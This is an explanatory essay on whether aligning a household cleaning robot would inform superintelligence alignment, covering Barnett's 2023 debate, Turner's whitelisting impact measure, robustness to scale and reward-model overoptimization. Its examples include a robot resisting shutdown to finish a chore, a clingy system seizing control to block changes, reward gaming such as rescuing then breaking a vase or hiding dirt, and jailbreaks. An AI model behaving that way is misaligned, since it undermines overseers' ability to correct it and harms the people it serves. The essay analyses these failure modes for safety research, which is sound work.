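# Would solving alignment for a household robot help align a superintelligence?

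## The cleaning robot and the dispute about it

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of it is about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has one to experiment on, so researchers study weaker systems and argue about how far the results would apply to a superintelligence. One example they use in this argument is a robot that cleans a house.

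In December 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett described a specific version of the example on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. He asked readers to suppose that between 2024 and 2029 someone builds an intelligent robot that cleans a room well, in reasonable time and as its user intends. The robot breaks no vase and causes no other serious side effect (an unwanted change a system makes to the world while doing its task). It respects every basic moral norm one can think of, and its owner can switch it off at any moment. Barnett thought that anyone who took the alignment writing of 2019 at face value would have to conclude that researchers had solved a substantial part of the alignment problem. He expected many people on the forum to answer that nobody had ever considered this the hard part.

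The description combines several properties. A moral constraint limits how a system may pursue its task, even when breaking the constraint would help. For example, the robot does not shove a toddler aside to reach a stain. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and does not try to prevent this or manipulate them. A robot that stops when its owner presses the button is still not corrigible if it has spent the morning persuading her not to press it. Behavioural alignment is weaker and means only doing what the operators intend in the situations observed, whatever the internal reasons.

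Later in the discussion, Barnett redescribed the robot in what he called a strong sense. It must genuinely follow all relevant moral constraints, allow shutdown, and do its job reliably in a wide variety of environments. The first version already included moral conduct and shutdown, but the range of environments and the word "genuinely" are new. "Genuinely" matters because an owner who watches the robot clean a hundred rooms can establish behavioural alignment only in those rooms. She can't tell by watching whether the robot would keep to its constraints if breaking them were ever to its advantage. In the strong version, Barnett stipulates that it would, and some of the disagreement probably comes from people picturing different robots.

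### Before Barnett

The household robot was a teaching example years earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, started with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that has no goals or values and needs none. It follows a procedure, so if a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba smears it across the living room. Conn said the value-alignment problem would arise with smarter household robots, which might exist by the late 2020s, also Barnett's timeframe.

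Since at least 2018, people have doubted how much we can learn about superintelligence from such a robot. That year Alex Turner, then new to the field, proposed whitelisting, a safeguard that penalises a system for any kind of change to its surroundings that is not on an approved list. His motivating example was breaking a vase. Turner was fairly confident that whitelisting helped with short- and mid-term safety, but he doubted that it was robust to scale, meaning that it would keep working as the system it was applied to became more capable.

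Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in the comments. He understood Turner to be saying that the approach was "helpful for aligning housecleaning robots", was not obviously helpful for aligning superintelligence, and probably stopped helping somewhere between the two. This was Demski's interpretation of Turner's own caveat, though people have since cited it as Demski's opinion of the cleaning robot. Both men thought the method would not scale, but they disagreed about whether work with that limit belonged in the alignment literature.

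Demski feared that the field would shift towards safety for self-driving cars and cleaning robots, and that money meant for the larger problem would go there too. He also feared that a large literature on safeguards that stop today's machines from breaking vases, but fail badly for very intelligent ones, could persuade people that installing those safeguards was enough. He did not object to the vase as an illustration. Turner replied that near-term and long-term work need not compete for the same people. He added that studying a simple safeguard until it fails might even show newcomers how deep the problem is, and that a rule against partial results would exclude much of the research at OpenAI and DeepMind. Demski agreed that research has to be incremental. He wrote that he would not have objected if Turner had presented whitelisting as something interesting that doesn't work, and he apologised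 for his tone.

Barnett based his case on *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), published the following February. It opens with the wish for household robots that do our chores. A chore changes the house into a state we like better, but most possible changes to a house are bad. Shah and Krasheninnikov attribute the difficulty to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The trained system gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out, and people leave out a great deal, mostly things that should stay as they are.

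Rohin Shah was then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The post first appeared on the Berkeley AI Research blog and was based on the paper *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, according to CHAI's news item *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019).

The vase also appears in AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), where Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door. A reward based only on being at the door favours the shortest path, which goes through the vase. The robot predicts that the vase will break, but the reward includes no penalty for breaking it.

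Shah and his co-authors proposed an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, that works backwards from the state of the room to infer what people want, without anyone stating a preference. People have already arranged the room to suit themselves, so its arrangement is evidence of what they want. The clearest example is a house of cards, because somebody spent effort building it and would presumably mind if it fell. Shah claimed success only in simple environments. His main aim was to show how much a system could learn from the state of its surroundings.

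### The exchange of December 2023

Barnett was answering a complaint that alignment theorists seldom bet on their views or make predictions that anyone could test before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He recalled instead that in 2019 people had seemed to hold firm views about what the problem was and to be open to revising them on new evidence, which he said had now arrived. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, seemed to him to understand what users meant and to do it. He used the robot to ask whether anyone would change their mind if a robot did the same in the case that Shah and Krasheninnikov had chosen.

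One commenter, who wrote the 2019 list "The Main Sources of AI Risk?", replied that they remembered explicit discussion of how solving the cleaning robot problem should not even count towards long-term safety, and quoted Demski's 2018 comment as proof. They also pointed to their list, where the problem was one of thirty entries.

Barnett called the Demski quotation weak evidence. Demski had asked for solutions that scale to superintelligence, and someone can ask for that without holding that *any* solution to the cleaning robot would be negligible progress, since some solutions might scale. Barnett thought it likely that whatever really solved the problem in the strong sense would keep working reasonably well above human intelligence, though maybe not all the way to what he called radical superintelligence. He added that his argument was not aimed at anyone who had consistently denied this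 for five years.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter recalled many people around MIRI complaining at the time that work of this kind missed the hard parts of aligning superintelligence. Barnett agreed that some had, but he remembered the usual complaint being that machine learning is inherently opaque and hard to align, so researchers should look for alternatives. There was also a milder version, that these methods would stop working once a system was generally intelligent, knew it had a shutdown button and could reason about what pressing it would mean. Barnett thought that by 2023 language models were close enough to that description for the prediction to look false.

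The commenter cited as an example a talk at CHAI in which Ryan Carey argued that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a scheme in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them, did not provide corrigibility. Barnett rejected the example because finding a flaw in one scheme is very different from predicting both that behavioural alignment, including shutdown, will be easy up to about human level and that the methods will fail above it. He recalled many people predicting the later failure, but very few saying that alignment would be easy up to human level.

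In response, someone in the thread asked what a person should now change their mind about if they had always doubted that such methods would scale to superintelligence and had no opinion about human-level systems. Barnett answered that aligned human-level systems could help align the next ones, and that methods which had scaled surprisingly far probably work well in general, even if they eventually fail.

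### Three claims

Barnett's answer shows that the participants were conflating at least three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the robot's solution would also work on a superintelligence, so that whatever design or training made the robot considerate would do the same for a system far more capable than people. A method with this property is called robust to scale. Turner and Demski both doubted that whitelisting has it. Barnett asserted a limited form of the claim for whatever method would produce the strong robot.

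Someone can reject that and still hold that the robot's success would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. If a method works at human level after its critics said it wouldn't, the critics were too pessimistic about something, even if the method later fails. The strength of this evidence depends on what people expected beforehand. A researcher who always thought that a human-level robot would be easy to align and a superintelligence hard would learn little from the robot's success, while one who expected both to be hard would learn a lot.

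The thread kept returning to the historical claim that earlier writers had called this very problem hard. Documents can partly settle that claim, but not whether a superintelligence would be hard to align. Even if every alignment researcher of 2019 was wrong about vases, a superintelligence could still be hard to align for unrelated reasons. Barnett said nearly this. Some of the old arguments still looked right to him, especially the difficulty of keeping a system reliable in situations unlike those it was trained on. Shah and Krasheninnikov had explicitly set that difficulty aside.

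### What the earlier writers had predicted

The 2019 post is good evidence for part of Barnett's historical claim. It stated a problem, illustrated it with a household robot and proposed a partial solution, and Barnett found no hint in the text that the researchers thought the problem trivial or the robot merely decorative. The paper behind the post said that it was challenging to write down a reward that captures human preferences, especially the preference for avoiding side effects. Other laboratories shared this view. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reported on several groups teaching robots preferences that people had never spelled out, and quoted the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh calling the results "first attempts at formalizing the problem". But the 2019 post did not predict that the problem would persist in a robot of human intelligence,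 or estimate how much of alignment it made up.

Shah wrote the Value Learning sequence, a series of forum essays that includes *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). In the 2023 thread, he reviewed his earlier opinions and wrote that until about the middle of 2019 he probably still considered the fragility of value a significant problem. This is the worry that an objective which omits even a small part of what people care about will lead to terrible results. The robot post was written during that period. By August he was less worried, because he had come to expect that AI systems would learn many of the same concepts as humans through ordinary training.

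Shah also warned against reading too much into posts for a machine-learning audience or into conference papers, where reviewers penalize authors for admitting certain motives. He had heard of a reviewer who called a paper technically solid but rejected it because they didn't believe in artificial general intelligence. He had also continued some projects partly because he liked to finish what he started and had a thesis to write. But his testimony supports Barnett on the narrow question of what Shah believed in February 2019.

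A commenter on the other side of the dispute, who wrote as part of MIRI, cited the institute's paper "The Value Learning Problem" to show that MIRI had stated its main worry in 2014 and 2015, in one of the seven core papers of its first research agenda. The worry was that machines capable enough to understand what people want could still have the wrong goals. According to the abstract, even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". The paper compares this with humans, who know what sex evolved for and use contraception anyway.

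Barnett replied that understanding an intention is different from acting on it, and that GPT-4 does both most of the time. He seems to be right that the paper doesn't help his opponents here. A cleaning robot of human intelligence could understand its designers' intentions, so the warning applies to it. MIRI's researchers predicted only that good behavior would not come automatically to such a machine, which is not quite a prediction that it would misbehave. The systems they hoped to design were also smarter than humans.

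Demski's 2018 comment shows that at least one prominent researcher had already said publicly that a safeguard might suit a cleaning robot but be useless for a superintelligence, so the distinction wasn't invented after GPT-4 to explain away good news. But Demski was discussing a particular safeguard, and the robots he had in mind were modest extensions of 2018 reinforcement learning. They were far less capable than Barnett's robot, which understands moral norms and works in almost any house. The comment contains no prediction about a robot like Barnett's.

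"The Main Sources of AI Risk?" listed thirty entries, a total that had grown to 35 by 2023. Its author counted one of the thirty as relevant. Barnett counted two: misspecified or wrongly learned goals, and the inability to specify any real-world goal at all. He added that the list was unranked, and that the problem came third if the order meant anything. The count doesn't measure how hard anyone thought an entry was, but a well-informed person in 2019 could have crossed this problem off and still had most of the list left to worry about.

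The researcher Ben Garfinkel had also used the example of a house-cleaning robot, but his argument fits neither camp. He argued that hand-written rewards are so inadequate that developers will need techniques from the alignment community before they can build anything that even looks as if it is trying to clean a house. In his view, the problem is real, and developers must solve it before they can build a working product.

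A researcher who had worked at OpenAI came closest in the thread to having predicted that the human-level part would go well. He said he had written repeatedly that AI systems would become good at predicting which behaviour people would rate highly long before they were catastrophically dangerous, and that by 2017 he expected training on human feedback to work pretty well for language models. He feared systems whose proposals people could no longer understand and systems that behave well only until they can get away with behaving badly. He conceded that nothing he published clearly states the 2017 expectation, though it shows in his choice of projects and in internal discussions. Barnett accepted that this record looked better than most and that he had overgeneralized about the field.

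So doubts about scaling were on the public record before 2019, but few people had written that they expected a human-level robot to be easy to align. A pessimist who says that aligning one would be no surprise is therefore relying largely on opinions that were rarely written down.

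## The case that a real solution would scale

Barnett had at least written down his own expectation, that a solution to the strong version of the robot would scale reasonably well past human intelligence. He didn't list his steps, but the description of the robot supplies most of them, and the argument seems to go like this:

1. In the strong version, the robot keeps to its moral constraints, accepts shutdown and works reliably almost anywhere.
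2. No robot could do this by following a list of rules or remembering the houses it trained in. Its method must cope with situations nobody foresaw, with values that conflict, and with the robot's own knowledge that it has an off switch.
3. A method that copes with all this at human level does not depend on the robot's limitations, so it will keep working for some distance as the system becomes more capable.
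4. The solution therefore scales reasonably well above human intelligence.

The first premise only restates Barnett's supposition, and the second is hard to deny. Turner's whitelist would probably fail within a week. If the owner's father collapses behind a locked bathroom door, the robot should break the door, but broken doors are unlikely to be on the list. A child may ask the robot to keep a secret that her mother would want to know. A robot of human-level intelligence also knows that it can't finish cleaning the kitchen if someone switches it off, which could give it a reason to resist. Demski's complaint was about safeguards that nobody expected to work in a robot this capable.

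So the argument depends most on the third premise, which a method could fail even if it satisfied the first two. Suppose people train the robot by watching it and rating each action as good or bad. They are good judges of housework, so they might end up with a robot that fits the strong description completely. But the same people couldn't judge a system's plans to redesign a power grid in ways no engineer understands, so their ratings would be of little use. The method would have depended on a limitation of the robot, because it worked only while people could check the result. Barnett could answer that people need to instil the values only once, in a system they can still judge, and that the values would then carry over to a more capable one. That may be true, but it assumes the third premise rather than supporting it.

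Barnett gave his reasons for believing something like the third premise in a separate forum discussion about language models. He distinguished two claims about consequentialist agents, which are systems that choose actions by how much they expect them to contribute to some outcome, and change plans when obstructed. The first is that developers could build a dangerous agent of this kind if they wanted to. The second is that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be one by default. If the second claim is true, the robot would stop obeying once it became intelligent enough, whatever method had made it obedient. Barnett thought the evidence supported only the first. GPT-4 could explain what would happen if someone switched it off, yet it showed no drive to preserve itself. He granted that it had less situational awareness (knowledge of what it is, who controls it and what would follow if it were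 shut down) than a human. But it had some, so he counted the ease of shutting it down as some evidence about systems with more.

Barnett made a related argument about moral constraints in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that GPT-4 generally follows the directions people intend rather than their literal words, and that it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that it was probably on the way to an adequate solution of the value identification problem, which is to find a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. An adequate function would do this about as well as people do. A developer could describe a situation to the model in ordinary language, ask whether the outcome would be bad, and use the answer.

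A commenter objected that this works for situations like those in the training data, but that people worried about superintelligence also want to know what sort of utopia it would try to build. The commenter thought it very unclear whether GPT-4 would answer that question correctly. Barnett replied that hardly any human could answer it either, and that a system with common-sense morality wouldn't need to, because it would avoid doing anything crazy and irreversible and would work out with people what to aim for.

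The best reason to expect moral constraints to scale seems to be that a system can be cautious without knowing exactly what is at stake. A robot that asks before throwing out an old letter doesn't have to know what the letter means to its owner. The same caution could be enough for a much more capable system, provided it still recognised which of its actions were drastic and still cared.

### Methods that had already gone further than expected

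Barnett's second, inductive argument is that a method which has already scaled surprisingly far is probably a good one. Developers made language models helpful largely by training them on human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Developers first used this method on much weaker models, and it still worked on GPT-4.

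Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who shares much of Barnett's optimism, made the same point about OpenAI's assistants. He listed five, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4, and considered each more robustly aligned than the one before. He saw no strong reason to expect the trend to reverse suddenly.

As an invented example, suppose a sound method works on each new generation of models with probability 0.95, and a poor one with probability 0.5. Five models in a row make four steps up. If the method works at all four, the odds that it is sound rather than poor rise about thirteenfold, since (0.95 ÷ 0.5)⁴ ≈ 13. But this record doesn't favour a sound method over one that works equally well until the system can overpower its developers and then fails. That method would also get through each of the first four steps with probability 0.95.

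The record is therefore good evidence against gradual decay, but almost no evidence against a sudden failure at a level no system has reached. To draw a conclusion about superintelligence from the record, Barnett also needs another reason to think a sudden failure is unlikely.

### What Barnett predicted

He did think so. In the discussion about language models, he agreed that the models of the time were only a "tiny bit agentic", meaning that they could do little on their own towards a goal over a long period. He expected them to become significantly more agentic in the next few years while remaining roughly as corrigible as they were. He thought people had seen enough to know that corrigibility probably wouldn't be hard to train into a system with ten to a thousand times as much compute.

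He also pictured systems gradually becoming more agentic over about four years, with no clear point at which they reached human level. They would stay more or less corrigible throughout, even after they had plainly passed human level, which he said might take longer than four years. He added that if researchers designed a proper test of situational awareness and GPT-5 or GPT-6 passed by a wide margin, it would probably still be easy to shut the system down or delete every copy, with no resistance by default.

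The behavior of AI agents in 2026 has cast some doubt on the forecast. It is more specific than most in this dispute, but its wording is still open to interpretation. Barnett gave no measure of corrigibility, so it's unclear what would count as "roughly equally". "By default" presumably excludes a system deliberately trained to resist, but it's less clear whether it excludes one that resists as a by-product of other training. Resistance of the second kind is more likely in a household robot. Nobody would train it to guard its off switch, but a company might well train it never to leave a job half done, and it could then resist being switched off partway through.

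The commenter debating Barnett doubted that their forecasts would differ soon enough to be useful. He or she expected corrigibility problems to stay mild while AI systems were worse than people at pursuing ambitious goals on their own, and to become severe at about the time the systems caught up, so both views predict few problems in the first few years. Barnett asked how sharp the change would be. The commenter wasn't sure, but agreed that slower progress would make a long period of half-agentic systems more likely, and that a forecast for that period would then be needed. Such a period would be the best test of Barnett's view. If obedience got steadily worse during it, he would be wrong, and if obedience held until systems were close to human level, his critics would have a weaker case that the trouble was still to come.

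Barnett wants people to become noticeably more optimistic than they were, because some of the problems they used to write about are on their way to being solved. This is a weaker claim than his critics sometimes suppose. He does not say that alignment is solved, or that what works on GPT-4 will work on a radical superintelligence, and he finds it plausible that alignment becomes very difficult above some level of intelligence. In his argument about value identification, he claimed only that GPT-4 can identify which outcomes are good, and explicitly set aside whether it cares about human values.

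He also said that his advice to build corrigible systems, and not to build the dangerous agents, depends on the corrigible systems being competitive. If a robot that resists interruption cleaned twice as many houses as a corrigible one, somebody would want to sell it.

### What developers can do to an AI and not to a person

Pope and Nora Belrose are similarly optimistic, but their argument doesn't involve a robot. Their late-2023 essay "AI is easy to control" compares AI systems with people and concludes that even superhuman AI will remain much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future. They add that each controllable generation of AI can help control the next. They put the risk that future AI causes human extinction at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn the way brains do,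 is much more pessimistic.

Pope had set out the comparison at more length earlier that year. He divided the ways of influencing a mind into three:

- Prompting is influence through what the mind perceives, such as an offer, a threat or an argument. A developer decides everything an AI system perceives and can try a thousand versions of a request on it without its remembering any of them.
- Training is influence through what it learns. Parents and schools shape a fraction of a child's experience and hope for the best. A developer chooses all the data, sets the reward for every action, and can test the result in millions of situations.
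- Cognitive intervention means changing the thinking directly. With people this seldom gets more precise than buying someone a drink to make them agreeable. Researchers do it to AI systems routinely.

AI systems are also easier to study than humans, because after an experiment a researcher can restore the system to exactly its earlier state and try something else. A $50 million procedure that made one human perfectly controllable would be a poor investment, but the same procedure for an AI would be worth the money because the developer can copy the result.

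Belrose and Pope call AI systems white boxes because the optimiser, the program that does the training, has access to every connection in the network and adjusts each one directly to improve the result. A parent can praise a child for telling the truth but can't directly strengthen the connections in the child's brain that produced that honesty. Readers often took the term to mean that researchers can look inside AI systems and understand them, but Pope told one critic that the point had almost nothing to do with that kind of research. The optimiser can adjust the connections without anyone knowing what they mean.

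A developer's access to the connections does not shrink as the system gets smarter, which is a reason to expect control to scale. In a comment under Byrnes's post, Belrose flatly denied that the argument works only for language models. She thinks it holds for nearly any system that people align by directly adjusting its connections.

Byrnes doubted that this control would help much with a system that thinks and learns on its own. A person can have an important idea about string theory while lying in bed staring at nothing, so controlling what a system perceives doesn't determine what it will think. A system that keeps learning after testing is also no longer quite the system its developers tested. Byrnes wrote that the experiments become invalid, or at least open to question, as soon as the system reads the morning newspaper.

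Belrose answered that developers can include the learning in the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in various environments and watching what happens. She accepted that such training is less stable, but the instability also makes systems less capable. Anyone who thinks it is a special danger needs to explain why it would damage alignment much more than capability, and without anyone noticing. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, added that someone who had studied him closely for a year would still understand him after he read a newspaper.

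Byrnes agreed about the newspaper, but thought it was more relevant to ask whether a person's values can change over years, since he expects companies to want generalists that learn whatever a job requires. That is the right question for a household robot, because a family might keep one for ten years and no developer will run a trial that long before selling it. Belrose's proposal would catch a change that shows up within weeks, and perhaps a slower one if the developer can speed up the robot's experience in simulation.

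A robot could also be controllable and still fall short of the strong version. Critics often cite jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Pope doesn't think jailbreaks show that current systems are uncontrollable, because the model is still under somebody's control, usually that of the last person to apply a technique to it. That is a fair answer to the fear of a machine with plans of its own, but a robot doesn't keep to its moral constraints if any dinner guest can talk it into opening the safe.

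A reader of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* quoted Pope's advice for preventing bad behaviour: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". The reader pointed out that this assumes the AI's developers are trying to align it. It also assumes they can tell which actions are bad, which is easy when a household robot breaks a vase.

In another comment under Byrnes's post, Sam Marks said he couldn't tell whether the essay was about systems far smarter than the smartest people or only about language models not much smarter than those people. He was very optimistic about the language models. For the far smarter systems, he found little in the essay beyond the hope that each generation of AI would keep the next aligned, and he asked Belrose and Pope for an argument.

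### Guardrails that engineers improve as they go

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, trusts design and ordinary engineering. In the design he favours, a person gives the system an objective, and the system looks for actions that would achieve it while satisfying built-in guardrails. A guardrail for a kitchen robot might forbid fast arm movements when the robot is holding a knife and someone is nearby. LeCun expects engineers to refine the guardrails step by step, as they did with aircraft engines, rather than get the whole set right at the first attempt.

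LeCun has little patience with thought experiments in which this goes wrong at once. In a 2019 debate, other researchers raised the case of a robot that is told to fetch coffee and resists being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. LeCun replied that this would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

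LeCun's comparison with engines makes his position depend less on the robot than Barnett's does. Barnett needs the method that made the robot considerate to keep working in more capable systems. LeCun could accept that every guardrail built for a kitchen robot will be useless for a superintelligence, just as a part from an early jet is useless in a modern one, as long as the practice of finding and fixing faults carries over. His argument therefore doesn't need Barnett's third premise, but it does depend on how the faults come to light. When a new engine breaks on a test stand, engineers lose the engine and learn why it broke. LeCun has to assume that a superintelligence's faults will also appear early and do limited damage.

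### What each argument takes for granted

Barnett relies most on continuity, the assumption that a somewhat more capable system is much like the one before it. Without it, neither his inference from the robot nor his induction from earlier models would apply to systems above human level. Pope makes the same assumption when he extends the trend in OpenAI's assistants. LeCun needs a weaker assumption, that each system resembles its predecessor closely enough for engineers to know where to look for faults.

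Trained values also have to generalise, so that a system that behaves well in training behaves well in new situations for the same reasons. Barnett stipulates that the robot's values generalise, but he has to argue that a superhuman system's values would too. Belrose and Pope rely on generalisation in any situation their tests don't cover. Millions of tests are a lot for a cleaning robot, but no test can put a system in a situation where it really has the power to overrule its developers. LeCun's approach depends less on generalisation because its guardrails are part of the design, though someone still has to make sure that the system recognises a person or a knife in an unfamiliar kitchen.

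LeCun's argument depends most on having time to correct errors. Belrose and Pope's also depends on it, because resetting and retraining a system helps only if the developer notices the problem while the system can still be reset. Barnett's could do without it for a while if the robot's method kept working for systems well above human level. But he concedes that the method may stop working at some point, and people would then need to find out before building a system they couldn't switch off.

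## The case that safeguards fail under stronger optimisation

Demski's technical objection to whitelisting was about optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for the action that scores best on its objective. He wrote that people can invent many measures of how much a system disturbs its surroundings, but that all of them create new problems when a system optimises them very hard. A weak robot can keep its disturbance score low only by leaving things alone, but a very intelligent one can find clever ways to lower the score that its designers didn't intend. Demski thought the interesting part of the problem was defining low impact precisely enough that the definition still holds up in a very intelligent system. If the same is true of safeguards in general, Barnett's third premise is false, because a method might work in a human-level robot only while the robot can't search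 any harder.

### Scaling up, scaling down and relative scale

Turner and Demski both took the term "robustness to scale" from *Robustness to Scale*, an essay that the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant published in February 2018. A safeguard is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the system being too weak to get round it. Garrabrant suggested checking this by imagining that the system achieved the maximum of whatever it is optimising. Designers may expect a system to do a task in a particular way, but a smarter system may find disastrous ways that they never thought of. Or they may add restrictions so that the best way of doing the task has a side effect they like, but a more capable system may get round the restrictions. For example, parents might lock the cupboards so that the robot has to tidy the toys onto low shelves where the children can reach them, but a robot that can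 pick locks could put the toys in the cupboards instead.

A safeguard can also depend on the system being capable enough, which means it isn't robust to scaling down. Garrabrant imagined a system that predicts people and takes only the actions those predicted people would approve of. If it predicts badly and builds many predictions on one another, the errors can multiply until the system is pursuing what looks like a random goal. He didn't think designers could keep such a system working as it got weaker, but they might make it fail gracefully. For example, a household robot that can't tell whether a bundle on the sofa is a coat or a baby should stop tidying.

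Robustness to relative scale concerns the parts of a single system. One part of a robot might suggest plans while another checks them for problems. If developers improve only the first part, the robot may come up with plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

A commenter on the essay was less interested in scaling down, because developers can measure whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail, and can often measure relative capabilities too. For example, the maker of a household robot can count how often it mistakes a baby for a coat. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post by the AI company Conjecture, takes the other side, though its author had only recently come to see why a solution should keep working in an AI that is not optimal or perfect. But nobody can make the same measurements on a superintelligence before it exists, so the argument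 about the robot is mostly about scaling up. Another commenter, with a background in complex systems, would not be fully satisfied even with a method that looked robust, because such properties usually hold only across some orders of magnitude. Barnett could accept that, since he claims only that the robot's solution would work for some distance above human level.

Garrabrant is very worried about any proposal that doesn't seem strongly robust to scale. He thinks AI is early on an S-shaped curve of capability, so large differences could appear quickly. He concedes that robustness is very difficult to achieve and that people may have to depend on systems without much of it, taking care not to push them too far, but he asks only that they realise they are doing so.

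### How a whitelist saves the vase

Turner described whitelisting in June 2018 under the name TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*. He chose to list acceptable changes because nobody can list everything bad that a robot might do to a house. The penalty for any other change comes on top of whatever reward the robot already gets for its task, and it works like this:

1. The robot divides its surroundings into objects and gives each object a set of probabilities, such as 0.9 that it is a vase and 0.1 that it is something else.
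2. After acting, it works out the probabilities again.
3. If probability has moved from one class to another and that change is not on the whitelist, the robot takes a penalty in proportion to the amount that moved.

Suppose the robot drives straight through the vase, and afterwards assigns a probability of only 0.05 to "vase" and almost all the rest to "broken glass". About 0.85 of the probability has moved from one to the other. If the designer set the penalty at ten points per unit of probability moved, the robot loses 8.5 points by taking the shortcut. A detour that loses it two points for the extra time is therefore the better choice, even though nobody told the robot about vases.

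The robot learns the whitelist from examples, such as videos of acceptable changes. Each entry works in one direction, so permission to mend a vase does not include permission to break one. A cruder measure, such as a penalty on the total distance that particles have moved, treats breaking a vase and saving one as equally bad. Turner quoted the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who described a system that is rewarded for preventing a vase from breaking but penalised for any difference from what would have happened anyway. The system rescues the vase, collects the reward and then breaks the vase to avoid the penalty.

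Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five squares by five. He rewarded the robots for reaching a goal square quickly and set no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning system broke more than 80 objects. With a whitelist, the same kind of system broke nothing and finished every level, as long as its simulated sensors weren't too noisy. Turner assumed that the world comes already divided into objects the robot can name, which he acknowledged made the problem easier.

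### What the whitelist does in a stronger system

Turner called a system clingy when it prevents other people's effects on the world as well as its own. A whitelisting robot is clingy because it is penalised for any change that isn't on its list of allowed changes, no matter who causes it. If cutting up boxes isn't on the list and a girl picks up scissors to turn a cardboard box into a castle, the robot will lose points unless it stops her. A weak robot can do little more than get in her way, but a stronger one could hide the scissors, or predict her plan a week ahead and throw out the box she would use. Demski suggested that a clingy superintelligence might try to control everything within reach so that it could install impact-reducing measures everywhere.

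He considered clinginess the most serious of the faults Turner had listed. He argued that a good safeguard should do no harm to a system that is already aligned. Whitelisting fails this test badly, because a considerate robot that would have let the girl build her castle gains a reason to interfere as soon as someone gives it the whitelist.

One obvious repair, penalising the robot only for changes it is responsible for, requires a definition of responsibility, and Turner couldn't find a satisfactory one. In his example, someone can start a forest fire with a match, talk another person into starting it, incite them without meaning to, or set off a long chain of accidents that ends in a fire. People treat the later cases as beyond their control, and Turner's first impression was that they do so because they are uncertain about the results of their actions. If they knew every outcome in advance,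 they would have chosen the fire in all four cases. This is a problem for scaling the safeguard, because a superintelligence would foresee much more than a person does and so would count as responsible for much more. Turner called it "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures", including his own.

Delayed effects cause a different problem. Demski pointed out that if the penalty covers only an action's immediate effects, the robot has no reason to prevent all the vases from falling over and breaking after it has finished. It could leave them balanced on the edge of a shelf. Designers could extend the penalty to later effects, but then the robot has a reason to hold everything still so that nothing breaks. Or it might do its task and then make the world look as much as possible as though it hadn't. Demski's example was a system that cures a patient of a fatal disease and then kills the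 patient, because a survivor would go on to cause all sorts of changes that aren't on the list.

Turner had noticed part of this problem. He wrote that, depending on how large the penalty is compared with the reward, the easiest way to prevent unlisted changes may be to put the relevant objects into some kind of protected stasis and then do the task. He thought this might not matter if the underlying objective was almost right and the designer had set the penalty properly. That is probably true, but the safeguard was supposed to make it less critical to get the objective right, and it would now depend on the objective being almost right.

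Some of the other faults have less to do with capability. A whitelist of physical changes imposes no penalty on a robot that passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive, however capable the robot is. One fault might even disappear in a more capable system. Turner's method ignores small shifts in probability as sensor noise, so damage that happens slowly enough escapes the penalty, but a system with good enough sensors wouldn't need to ignore them. But learning can also make the whitelist less effective. A robot that at first treats the floor as one object may later treat it as a collection of tiles, and then removing a tile no longer counts as breaking the floor.

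Demski also suggested that a robot could avoid the penalty by being confident in advance about what it would do, because its beliefs wouldn't shift when it acted. Turner answered that Demski had misread the method, which compares the robot's beliefs about the actual world at one moment with its beliefs at the next, not with what it had expected.

Turner agreed with Demski that the interesting thing was a notion of low impact that stays correct under pressure, but said that he hadn't been able to see this at the outset and that the existing literature had hardly discussed it. He had deliberately made the problem easier to find out which difficulties remained, and found that clinginess did. Two weeks later he posted a possible solution to clinginess, noting that it had drawbacks of its own. He proposed a new impact measure that September, and in October 2019 he published "World State is the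 Wrong Abstraction for Impact", which in effect gave up the idea behind whitelisting. This sequence is fairly good evidence for his view that a partial solution can show where the difficulty lies.

Demski softened his objection to publishing such work and did not pursue his criticism about confidence, but he withdrew none of his other criticisms.

### Why a stronger search finds the gaps

Stronger optimisation can make any proxy fail, not only a whitelist. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Suppose a robot's objective is the score that its owner gives the living room each evening. Ordinary actions such as vacuuming improve both the score and the room, but sweeping dirt under the rug improves only the score. A robot that considers ten possible actions may never find that one. If it considers ten million, it will find many that the owner would overrate, and because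 it picks the action with the highest score, it will tend to pick one of those. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their proxy was a reward model, a model that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people, and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's judgements. They then optimised answers to score highly on a smaller model and measured how the gold reward changed.

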